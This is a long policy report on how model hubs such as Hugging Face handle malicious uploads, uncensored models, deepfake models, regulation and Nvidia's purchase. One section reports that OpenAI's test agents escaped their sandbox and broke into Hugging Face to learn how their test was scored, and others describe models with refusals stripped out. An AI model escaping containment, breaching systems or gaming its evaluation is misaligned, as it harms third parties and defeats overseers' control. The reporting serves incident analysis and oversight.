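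The malicious code in both the fake privacy tool and the agent's second model was outside the weights, where safetensors offers no protection. Attackers have also used the hub only for storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a group that spread malware through a separate software registry and stored the malware and stolen data on Hugging Face.

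Hugging Face acted quickly once someone reported these models, so the larger problem was how long they went unnoticed. Outside researchers found most of them, which is a strong practical argument for the partnerships. Because screening produces false alarms and misses some malicious models, the presence or absence of a warning does not prove whether a model is safe.

### GPT-4chan and the limits of a warning

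As early as June 2022, Hugging Face had to deal with a harmful model that contained no malware. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had trained a language model, GPT-4chan, on several years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. He let it post thousands of messages on the board without telling the board's users, and he uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

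The model wrote like the users of that board, as he had trained it to. Supporters saw some research value in it, for instance in studying or detecting hate speech. Critics objected both to the experiment on unsuspecting people and to giving everyone a tool for producing abuse. Hugging Face at first kept the model available, with warnings on its page, but switched off the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. It then blocked downloads, but copies remained available elsewhere.

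The case shows why a model is harder to judge than a post. A moderator can read an abusive message and decide whether it breaks the rules, but most of a model's output doesn't exist yet when the moderator reviews it, and both researchers and harassers can use the same weights. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy*, which explains the company's current rules, similarly says that models carry risks that require more analysis than static content does.

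### From a report to a removal

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, private information published without permission, and material that infringes intellectual property, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, a service that records the terms of online platforms. The policy also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

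The process after an upload runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone reports the model. A menu on its page lets any user choose a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describe the problem. This opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. People can also email the company's safety team.
2. Hugging Face's staff review the report.
3. The staff choose a response. They may ask the owner to make changes, lower the model's ranking, add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, limit how people interact with the page, disable or remove the model, or suspend the owner's account. ConductAtlas quotes this list from the policy, which leaves room for other measures as well.
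4. The owner can fix the problem or object. A machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* gives two routes for objections: a complaint to the company's legal address or an approach to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company.

Copyright complaints have a more formal procedure. If the repository owner files a valid counter-notice, the person who complained has 14 US business days to take legal action.

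A notice can be fairly friendly. In *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad, a member of Hugging Face's staff, told the owner of an application that its gallery contained material that broke the policy. The owner could still open and edit the application, and only had to clean up the gallery, add safeguards and reply to the message to get it back online. In another case, *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, no-mad just asked for the warning tag.

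When reports are discussed publicly, the owner learns what the complaint is, and other users can correct a mistake or add evidence. But a woman who finds a model trained to produce sexual images of her is unlikely to want a public conversation about it, which could also lead more people to the model. Hugging Face would do well to offer the email address beside the public button so that people in her position can complain privately.

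The company's terms of service also let it remove content as it sees fit, and ConductAtlas notes that those terms, unlike the content policy, specify no appeal. This discretion helps staff deal with new kinds of harm, but it makes their decisions hard to predict and sometimes hard to explain. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who studied moderation at several hubs including Hugging Face and Civitai, pointed to two models of a singing Xi Jinping that Hugging Face had removed. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that similar models of Joe Biden were still available. Hugging Face may have had a good reason for the difference, but users could not tell what it was.

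### Uncensored models

The hardest decisions now concern uncensored models, which are derivatives with most of their training to refuse harmful requests removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a November 2026 investigation published by the news site Transformer, reported that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Many were still there in November. The count depends on uploaders tagging their models honestly, so the true number could well be higher.

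In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same account continued to offer other models without safeguards, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. Other accounts advertised models for cyberattacks, and the makers of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Transformer asked why it had removed one model with this kind of label and not the others.

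The content policy explains part of the difference. It bans models "designed" for breaking into systems, but someone who removes a model's refusals may have another purpose, such as writing crime fiction or testing a company's defences. Defenders of uncensored models often argue that the models merely answer the question. A hub that applies this rule therefore has to infer a model's purpose from its page. The removed model's purpose was clear from its name, but the policy would have been much harder to apply if its maker had called the same dangerous weights "unrestricted".

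A test of advertised purpose still helps by stopping people from promoting models as weapons and making such models harder to find. But it catches only uploaders careless enough to advertise a harmful purpose, and it doesn't account for the model's capabilities. An uncensored copy of a small, old model may add almost nothing to what people can already do, but GLM-5.3 is more capable. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test after researchers removed its restrictions.

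Hugging Face could set its strictest conditions for derivatives of the few open models with the most dangerous abilities. For example, it might require manual approval for downloads of any uncensored version of GLM-5.3, whatever the version's page claims, but not for downloads of thousands of weaker models. Staff would have to review the list of covered models as more capable ones came out. They would also have to find derivatives whose makers had not named the original model, so the rule would miss some. But it would focus attention on the models that matter most, and users could see why the rule applied to their models.

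Lowering a model's ranking is another underused option. Tags that mark a model as uncensored help people find it. Hugging Face already has the power to unrank content and could keep such models out of search results and recommendations without deleting them. People with a direct link and a legitimate use would lose very little.

### Models of real people and Civitai's change of rules

A small derivative of an image model can reproduce the face and body of one individual. In 2025, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt at Oxford counted almost 35,000 deepfake models of this kind available for download, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models they examined depicted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to people with modest Instagram followings.

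In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders a short period before removing their work, which gave users time to organise an archive through Discord. By July, Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of these models. About 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face by then, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

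Payment processors can get a hub to act quickly because it can hardly run a paid service without them. Their main concern is the risk to their own business, and they do not have to balance free expression against harm or hear appeals from people whose harmless models are removed. Here their pressure led to a rule that many victims of deepfakes would welcome. Processors could just as easily use the same power to make a hub remove lawful material that a card company found embarrassing.

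Hugging Face responded more slowly. A company spokesperson told Transformer in July 2025 that people who knew of such content should report it on the site or by email. The company did not answer when asked whether it was looking for the models itself. After Transformer sent it the addresses of all the models in its article, Hugging Face removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A system that relies on reports leaves victims and journalists to find the models.

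### Child-safety commitments

Hubs have made firmer promises about child sexual abuse material. In April 2024, ten companies including Civitai, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI committed to principles from Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology. The principles apply to hosting models as well as training them, and the companies agreed to share their progress. Thorn has since published progress reports on some of them, including Civitai. Most partnerships have had less follow-up than this, although a company's account of its own conduct is weaker evidence than an outside inspection.

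In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns. The regulator had found that Australians were downloading models from hubs such as Hugging Face and using them to make sexual images of children, including real children and survivors of abuse. The new terms require uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people will use their models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

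If Hugging Face learns from a user's report or its own checks that someone has broken this rule, it must act or it could face enforcement under Australian law, with penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The change applies to all account holders, so one country's regulator has altered the rules for the whole site. Unlike this law, none of the voluntary partnerships allows an outside body to punish a failure.

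"Appropriate steps" is vague, however. For a developer training an image model, it might mean removing sexual images from the training data or checking that the finished model cannot produce abuse material. For someone uploading a compressed copy of another person's model, the requirement is much less clear. eSafety confirmed that Hugging Face had changed its terms but published no enforcement figures with its announcement. A yearly count of reports, removals and suspended accounts under the new rule would show whether it had changed anything in practice.

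### Whether removal only moves a model elsewhere

The usual objection to taking models down is that they reappear on another site, perhaps one with fewer rules, and there is good evidence that this happens. The Civitai archive moved thousands of models to Hugging Face within about two months. The *Monet* survey found that many image models advertised for prohibited or restricted uses had copies on another hub, and that some were still accessible after a ban. Removal can also draw attention to a model and prompt people to save it.

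A model that survives somewhere may still lose most of its users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from distributing such models freely to everyone. The figures from Civitai give his view some support. Volunteers had organised to rescue the models Civitai deleted, but the 5,000 on Hugging Face amounted to at most a tenth of them. More will have ended up on other sites or private computers, where fewer people are likely to find them. The makers of the fake OpenAI tool also seem to have valued visibility, since they apparently faked hundreds of likes.

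How much removing a model helps probably depends on who would misuse it. A schoolboy who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the first site he tries has no suitable model, and there are many people like him, so even a small obstacle could prevent a lot of abuse. A criminal group planning a ransomware attack will spend hours looking for another copy, so taking down an uncensored model achieves little against it unless other hubs do the same. For such groups, the developer's decision to publish the original weights matters far more.

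No known study has measured how a model's total downloads, including those of copies on other sites, change after a hub removes it. Hugging Face could test part of this without deleting anything. It could hide a random half of a few hundred borderline models from search and recommendations for three months, then compare the two groups' downloads and those of their copies on Hugging Face.

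## Responding to a security incident together

Uploaded files can endanger the hub as well as the people who download them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. Agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. Without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, starting with a malicious dataset, to look for ways to pass the test.

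The harm to Hugging Face's users seems to have been small. The agents took login credentials and private code, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test, according to the company's finding quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The two companies had no known earlier agreement to follow, so they had to work out their response as they went.

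### From the break-in to the August reports

The main sources for the dates are Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face's systems | |
| July 13–15 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and starts shutting it down | 2–4 days |
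| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose model was responsible | 1–3 days |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data | 1 day |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to agents attacking the company's own systems | 2 days |
| July 20 | The two companies match stolen credentials, and OpenAI recognises that its models were probably responsible | 1 day |
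| July 21 | Joint announcement | 1 day |
| By July 28 | Hugging Face publishes a technical post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI | Up to 7 days |
| July 29 | Outside researchers start work at OpenAI's offices | At least 1 day |
| August 5 | OpenAI presents a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference | 7 days |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports | 21 days |

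The detection date is approximate because Hugging Face's disclosure, published on a Thursday, gives it only as earlier that week.

Hugging Face began containing the attack before anyone knew where it came from. OpenAI was slower, taking nine days after the agents' first entry to realise that they were its own. The July 19 alert was about a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems, and without that attack the company might have taken much longer to make the connection. The two security teams went public within a day of matching the credentials.

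The two companies might have identified the source sooner. OpenAI first called Hugging Face on July 17, as a worried customer. Three days later, Hugging Face told OpenAI that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in the investigation. It is not publicly known when Hugging Face found that name. If it had the name by July 17, exchanging technical evidence that day could have exposed the source two days before the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

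In the joint announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. An internal alert did flag the activity, but the announcement left out how OpenAI learned of its role in the break-in, which Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI learned of it when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them.

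OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff investigated another alert, linked it to the same kind of test and advised that the test could continue. After a third warning on July 5, OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests two days later. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, published the same day, uses the weaker "could have".

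Both companies brought in outside forensic specialists, including CrowdStrike on OpenAI's side. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned fixes.

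Even within these limits, Wijk and colleagues changed the account of what had happened. On July 21, OpenAI had described an attempt to steal test solutions. The researchers found that about 700 agents had taken part and that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The researchers also acknowledged that their report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

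### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI listed five actions in the July 21 announcement and promised a technical report, which it delivered 36 days later. It has reported progress on all five actions.

| Promise | Reported since | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the incident with Hugging Face | OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem | Both companies |
| Give Hugging Face a place in its trusted access programme | Done; no public account of how Hugging Face has used it | OpenAI |
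| Disclose the software flaw the agents had exploited and help fix it | OpenAI worked with the software's maker, JFrog, to reproduce the flaws and check the patches | OpenAI and JFrog |
| Put strict controls on its research systems | OpenAI removed the exploited software from the test environment and cut internet access; other controls are unfinished | OpenAI |
| Strengthen protections during training and tests | OpenAI now requires automated monitoring when its stronger models use tools in training or tests; automatic shutdown is unfinished | OpenAI |

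Only the joint investigation requires continuing work from both companies, and no known public document sets out what each must hand over or for how long. Hugging Face made separate promises, such as contacting anyone affected, and reported that serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day.

The tighter controls on OpenAI's tests are the most important promise, because they are meant to prevent a repeat. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because OpenAI improved it with this incident in mind.

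Some of the work is also unfinished. The technical report lists tools that OpenAI "is developing" under the heading "Changes made", including one to stop a particular kind of test across the whole company. No outside check of the new controls is publicly known.

Fortune (2026) reported that the controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so Hugging Face can hardly treat them as promises made to it, and OpenAI could relax them without its agreement.

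Hugging Face also asked for two things that were not on OpenAI's list. On July 25, after meeting OpenAI executives, its chief executive Clément Delangue called for the details of the hack to be open to study and for $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). The first request meant releasing the agents' traces, the records of what they did. By July 27, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request (eWeek, *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*). The August reports quoted extracts from the traces, but on September 2 Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that OpenAI still had not released the logs. No known public record shows that OpenAI has since met either request.

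### When safeguards lock out the defender

Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. The company estimated that the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

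An attacker who wants to improve malicious code and a defender who wants to understand it may send a model the same text. A filter that sees only that text must block both requests or allow both. Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a defender also risks having its account flagged during an incident. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said closed models had failed his own team in a similar way on defensive security work.

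Providers had good reason to be strict. In June, Forlini reports, the US government had blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models after hearing that someone had bypassed the cyber safeguards on one of them. A provider under that kind of pressure will not relax its filters for everyone who claims to be the victim of an attack.

A trusted access programme avoids this problem by verifying defenders in advance. Hugging Face's place in OpenAI's programme came too late for this attack but should help it in the next one. It does not entitle Hugging Face to the same access to other companies' models. The July disclosure did not name the providers whose filters had blocked Hugging Face.

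Using a hosted model also means sending the evidence to another company. Hugging Face's logs referred to stolen credentials, some of which might still have worked. With trusted access in the week of July 13, Hugging Face might well have sent those logs to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. With GLM-5.2, none of the data left Hugging Face's servers.

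A hub therefore needs both kinds of access. It can routinely use the strongest hosted models to search its own systems for weaknesses, and keep a capable open model on its own machines for emergencies. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. The best check would be a rehearsal with records from an old attack, because SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that response tools may not work on real attack material. The rehearsal would also show how much the model misses, which matters because Hugging Face has published no known comparison of GLM-5.2's accuracy with that of other models. A small hub without the hardware to run such a model could borrow it.

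Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Others drew broader lessons in favour of open models, including the Open Secure AI Alliance a few days later.

### What to settle before the next incident

A developer and a hub could agree on most of what they need in a page or two. They should start by naming security contacts who can be reached at any hour and are authorized to exchange technical evidence. Apparently no such exchange took place when OpenAI called as a customer on July 17, but one on July 20 connected the two investigations within a day. The contacts could compare hashes of stolen credentials to find matches without either company showing the other its list.

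The time limit for notifying a partner should run from the first sign that a test may have reached the partner's systems, even if nobody has confirmed it. A limit of a day or two from discovery would have changed very little in July, because OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials the day after the July 19 alert. In May, agents in a separate training run used other people's leaked credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July break-in. But if it had noticed at the time and told Hugging Face within 24 hours, Hugging Face would have had about six weeks' warning that OpenAI's agents could reach its site.

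Early notice will produce some false alarms, but a short message that the developer is looking into something is easy to send, and the hub can decide how seriously to take it. OpenAI's new response plan provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but has no published deadline for doing so. The 30-minute rule covers only OpenAI's own staff.

The partners should also agree on who can stop a test. OpenAI staff started shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert, but the company didn't stop all training and use of the model mainly responsible until July 25. An agreement could let a hub demand an immediate pause if it has evidence that a test is reaching its systems. Developers would worry that a hub might halt expensive research by mistake, so the pause could end after 24 hours unless the evidence held up.

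The agreement should require both partners to preserve their logs and should let the hub see everything the agents did on its systems. Outside investigators need access to the whole incident, including the early warnings and the fixes. OpenAI deserves credit for showing outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and inviting them back when they found gaps, but the dates it chose left out the events of May and the attack on its own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved.

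Publishing logs is harder than sharing them with a partner because they can contain working credentials, unfixed flaws and customers' data. OpenAI also limited the outside researchers to thirty direct quotations of its models' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. The partners could agree to publish redacted logs within, say, 90 days and to let an outside reviewer settle disputes about what to remove.

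A general promise of emergency model access should be backed by named people at the hub and at each provider. The hub should have several staff members approved in advance, preferably by more than one provider, and each provider should have someone who can quickly restore an account that a filter has blocked. In July, Hugging Face had to find another model while it was still dealing with the attack.

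Each partner should be free to announce a breach of its own systems without the other's approval. Hugging Face did this on July 16, while much was still uncertain, and OpenAI contacted it the next day. Corrections should be dated, as OpenAI's updates of July 28 and 29 were. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly prefers this to silently changing a published account.

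Joint statements need more care. The July 21 statement was headlined as a partnership between the two companies to address the incident, and it ended with Delangue thanking OpenAI. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*. Partners could limit a joint statement to facts they have both checked, and the developer could publish a separate account of its own mistakes.

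The agreement should also cover costs, most simply by requiring the partner whose systems caused the breach to pay the other's reasonable costs of investigation and repair. This would keep money from complicating the inquiry. In July, Hugging Face was asking OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing while the two companies were still jointly investigating the incident.

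## Holding the partners to their commitments

Hugging Face had no known contract entitling it to anything it asked of OpenAI after the July break-in. Most members of safety partnerships are in the same position, so if a partner breaks a promise, the others have to find some other way to put pressure on it.

### Ways to enforce a promise

A contract gives the clearest remedy. If a developer agreed to warn a hub within 24 hours and failed to, the hub could sue for its losses. But normally only the parties can sue, so a user whose data leaked because of the late warning would have no claim under the contract unless its terms gave users one. The hub would also find it hard to prove how much the delay cost it, so the partners can agree in advance on a fixed payment for late warnings.

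A hub can penalize a developer without going to court by delisting its models. This threatens small developers far more than large ones. If Hugging Face took down gpt-oss-120b, it would inconvenience many users who had done nothing wrong, and OpenAI could post the weights somewhere else the same day. A large developer can also threaten the hub by launching its next model on another site. Neither is likely to go that far over a missed deadline. A smaller penalty would be a more believable threat, such as a notice on the developer's page that a promised safety report is overdue.

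| Means | Known use | Who could complain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | No published contract sets out safety duties for a developer and a hub; terms of service bind uploaders | The parties |
| Delisting | Hugging Face removes models that break its content policy, but no known partnership uses removal to punish a broken promise | Anyone can report a model; its owner can object |
| Public reporting | Thorn publishes progress reports on some companies that made child-safety commitments, including Civitai | Anyone, though only publicity follows |
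| Outside audit | METR reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests and helped to study the July incident, both times at OpenAI's invitation | The auditor, if its terms allow |
| Regulators | eSafety got Hugging Face to change its terms; no known partnership gives a regulator a role | Usually anyone can alert a regulator, which decides whether to act |
| Courts | No known lawsuit over a broken partnership promise | A party to a contract, an injured person or a government, depending on the law |

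Publicity works best on companies that need the public's trust, and the quality of an audit depends on how much access the auditor gets. Regulators and courts can force an unwilling company to obey the law, but most partnership promises go beyond what any law requires.

### Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face

Enforcement became more pressing on September 3, 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI models, and its chief executive, Huang, said in the announcement that it had also published more than 500 models on the hub. The price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). A year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to stay independent (Fortune, 2026).

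Nvidia and Huang made four main promises:

- Hugging Face will remain an open platform for the whole AI ecosystem.
- Model makers and users can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose.
- The platform will continue to support chips from other manufacturers.
- Nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it.

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these promises, found the first three in Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Huang made the fourth on his personal account and Nvidia's blog, but it is not in the filing.

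The difference matters because misleading investors in a filing is illegal. Shareholders who lost money could sue over it, but a developer whose model had vanished from search results could not. US law also gives companies some protection for statements about their plans. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises, though it chooses its own cases.

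Huang, who made the fourth promise, was also less secure in his job than he had seemed in September. Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on November 11, then reinstated him, and he returned on December 1. For those three weeks, he held no post at Nvidia, the company that would have to keep the promise. While he was away, Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face had reaffirmed that company's commitment to open-source AI.

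### The competition reviews

The purchase is not complete. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved.

Two people told Reuters that the US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. As of October 29, the department had not announced a challenge or a "second request", the formal demand for documents that begins an in-depth review, according to a Taiwanese news report (Fang, 2026).

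The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that the investigation also covers Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too, so how it has handled the software should be one of the better guides to how it will treat Hugging Face. France has a separate investigation of Nvidia, which its competition authority said in July was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

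There is no public record of an EU merger review yet, though MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the openness promises will be central to both US and EU reviews. Regulators have stopped an Nvidia acquisition before, when the company gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022, two months after the Federal Trade Commission sued. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by the software company noze, warns against relying too heavily on that precedent, because Nvidia's competitors build their chips on Arm's designs, whereas Hugging Face distributes models that other companies have already made.

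A merger review could turn Nvidia's promises into binding conditions. According to noze, authorities that approve this sort of deal usually ask for equal access and for products to keep working together. Such conditions would protect a rival chip maker well but do little for someone who thought Hugging Face had left a dangerous model online because it was popular. In the United States, normally only the government could go to court to enforce them.

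### Safety decisions with a conflict of interest

Nvidia's promises concern chips, clouds and access, and none covers how Hugging Face will make safety decisions. Read literally, the promise that people can upload whatever they choose even conflicts with the hub's existing content policy. After the purchase, several routine decisions could affect Nvidia's other businesses:

| Decision | What Nvidia could gain | A possible safeguard |
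|---|---|---|
| Removing or gating a model | Less competition for its own models or chips | Written reasons and an outside appeal |
| Ranking models in search | More downloads for its own models | Published ranking rules |
| Choosing safety tests and evaluators | Tests that suit its own models | An outside body makes the choice |
| Handling private uploads and warnings of flaws | Early knowledge of a rival's plans or weaknesses | Access limited to named Hugging Face staff |
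| Responding to an incident | Good relations with a large customer | The hub's right to publish its own account |

GLM-5.3 shows how hard the first decision could be. Its uncensored versions raise real safety concerns, but noze notes that GLM-5.3's model card also explains how to run it on Ascend chips, made by Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei. If an Nvidia-owned hub restricted every uncensored version of GLM-5.3, many people would suspect it of protecting Nvidia's chip business, even if the decision were entirely justified.

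The risk that Nvidia will be too lenient with harmful models is probably greater than the risk that it will remove rivals' models. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run more models, whoever made them. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026), the analyst Zeus Kerravala treats this as reassuring because Nvidia does not need any one model to win. Nvidia does have less reason to remove rivals' models as a result, but it also has a reason to go easy on a harmful model that millions of people download.

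OpenAI is a major Nvidia customer, and Nvidia has invested in it. If Nvidia had owned Hugging Face at the time of the July incident, Hugging Face might have hesitated before making public demands of OpenAI.

Hugging Face has always had such interests. It trains models itself, and its investors included AMD, Intel and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). But no single one of these competing chipmakers owned the company, and Nvidia will now buy out the others.

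Nvidia and Hugging Face have answered some of these concerns. In CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), an interview transcript, Huang argued that Nvidia gains whenever AI advances, so it has no need to favour its own hardware. Delangue said the founders would stay and run a neutral platform independently within Nvidia. He also told reporters that "everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it", meaning anyone can copy the company's published code and start their own version.

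Kerravala considers that threat stronger than any promise, because Nvidia paid for the trust of Hugging Face's users and would lose it by biasing the platform. Programmers can switch easily by changing one setting in Hugging Face's software, which contacts the company's own site by default. But a rival hub would have to attract uploaders, store millions of models and persuade security companies to scan them. Users would also leave only if they noticed the problem, and a slight bias in search rankings is very hard to notice.

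The purchase could also improve safety. Scanning and evaluation cost money, and Hugging Face had little for a site of its size. Nvidia has said it wants to help with safety and model evaluation, among other things. But neither company is known to have said publicly who will decide on removals, ranking or the choice of evaluators after the sale. Kerravala says one thing to watch over the next year is whether Hugging Face keeps independent control of hub policy.

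Hubs could publish their removals broken down by the original model's developer, so that outsiders can check them for bias. Suppose Hugging Face acted on 10% of reports about derivatives of Nvidia's models and 30% of reports about derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. The gap might only mean that people make more harmful versions of Qwen. An outside reviewer could test this by judging a sample of reports from each group with the developers' names hidden. If the reviewer would have acted on 20% of each group, Hugging Face would need to explain the gap.

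### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on their "provider". Article 3 defines this as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". A developer that uploads a model to Hugging Face is therefore its provider. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat the developer as the provider when a model is hosted on someone else's repository.

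Hugging Face does not seem to be a distributor of those models either. The Act defines a distributor as a company that makes "an AI system" available, and it distinguishes systems from models. The applications on Hugging Face could count as systems, but a distributor's main duties apply only to high-risk ones, such as software that sorts job applicants.

Article 53 mainly requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or limit the number of users, so Meta's Llama licence would not qualify because it requires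 very large companies to seek permission.

The open-source exemption also disappears when a model poses "systemic risk". Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common estimate of training effort is

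*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters in use at any one time and *D* is the number of words and word fragments in the training data. Moonshot's Kimi K2 from July 2025 uses 32 billion parameters at a time and learned from 15.5 trillion fragments, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. That is less than a third of the threshold, although Kimi K2 was one of the strongest open models of its day. The Commission can still add a model to the group by decision.

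Derivatives are even less likely to be covered. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the maker of an uncensored GLM-5.3 would have no duties under these rules.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask them to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". For open weights, a recall would mostly mean asking hubs to take down copies. Companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain to the Commission about its provider. A hub that runs a chatbot on the model would have this right, but one that only stores the files probably would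 not.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers hubs in much more detail. Under Article 6, a company that stores other people's content is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts "expeditiously" once it finds out. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor uploads. These provisions encourage a hub to respond to reports but give it little reason to search for harmful models itself.

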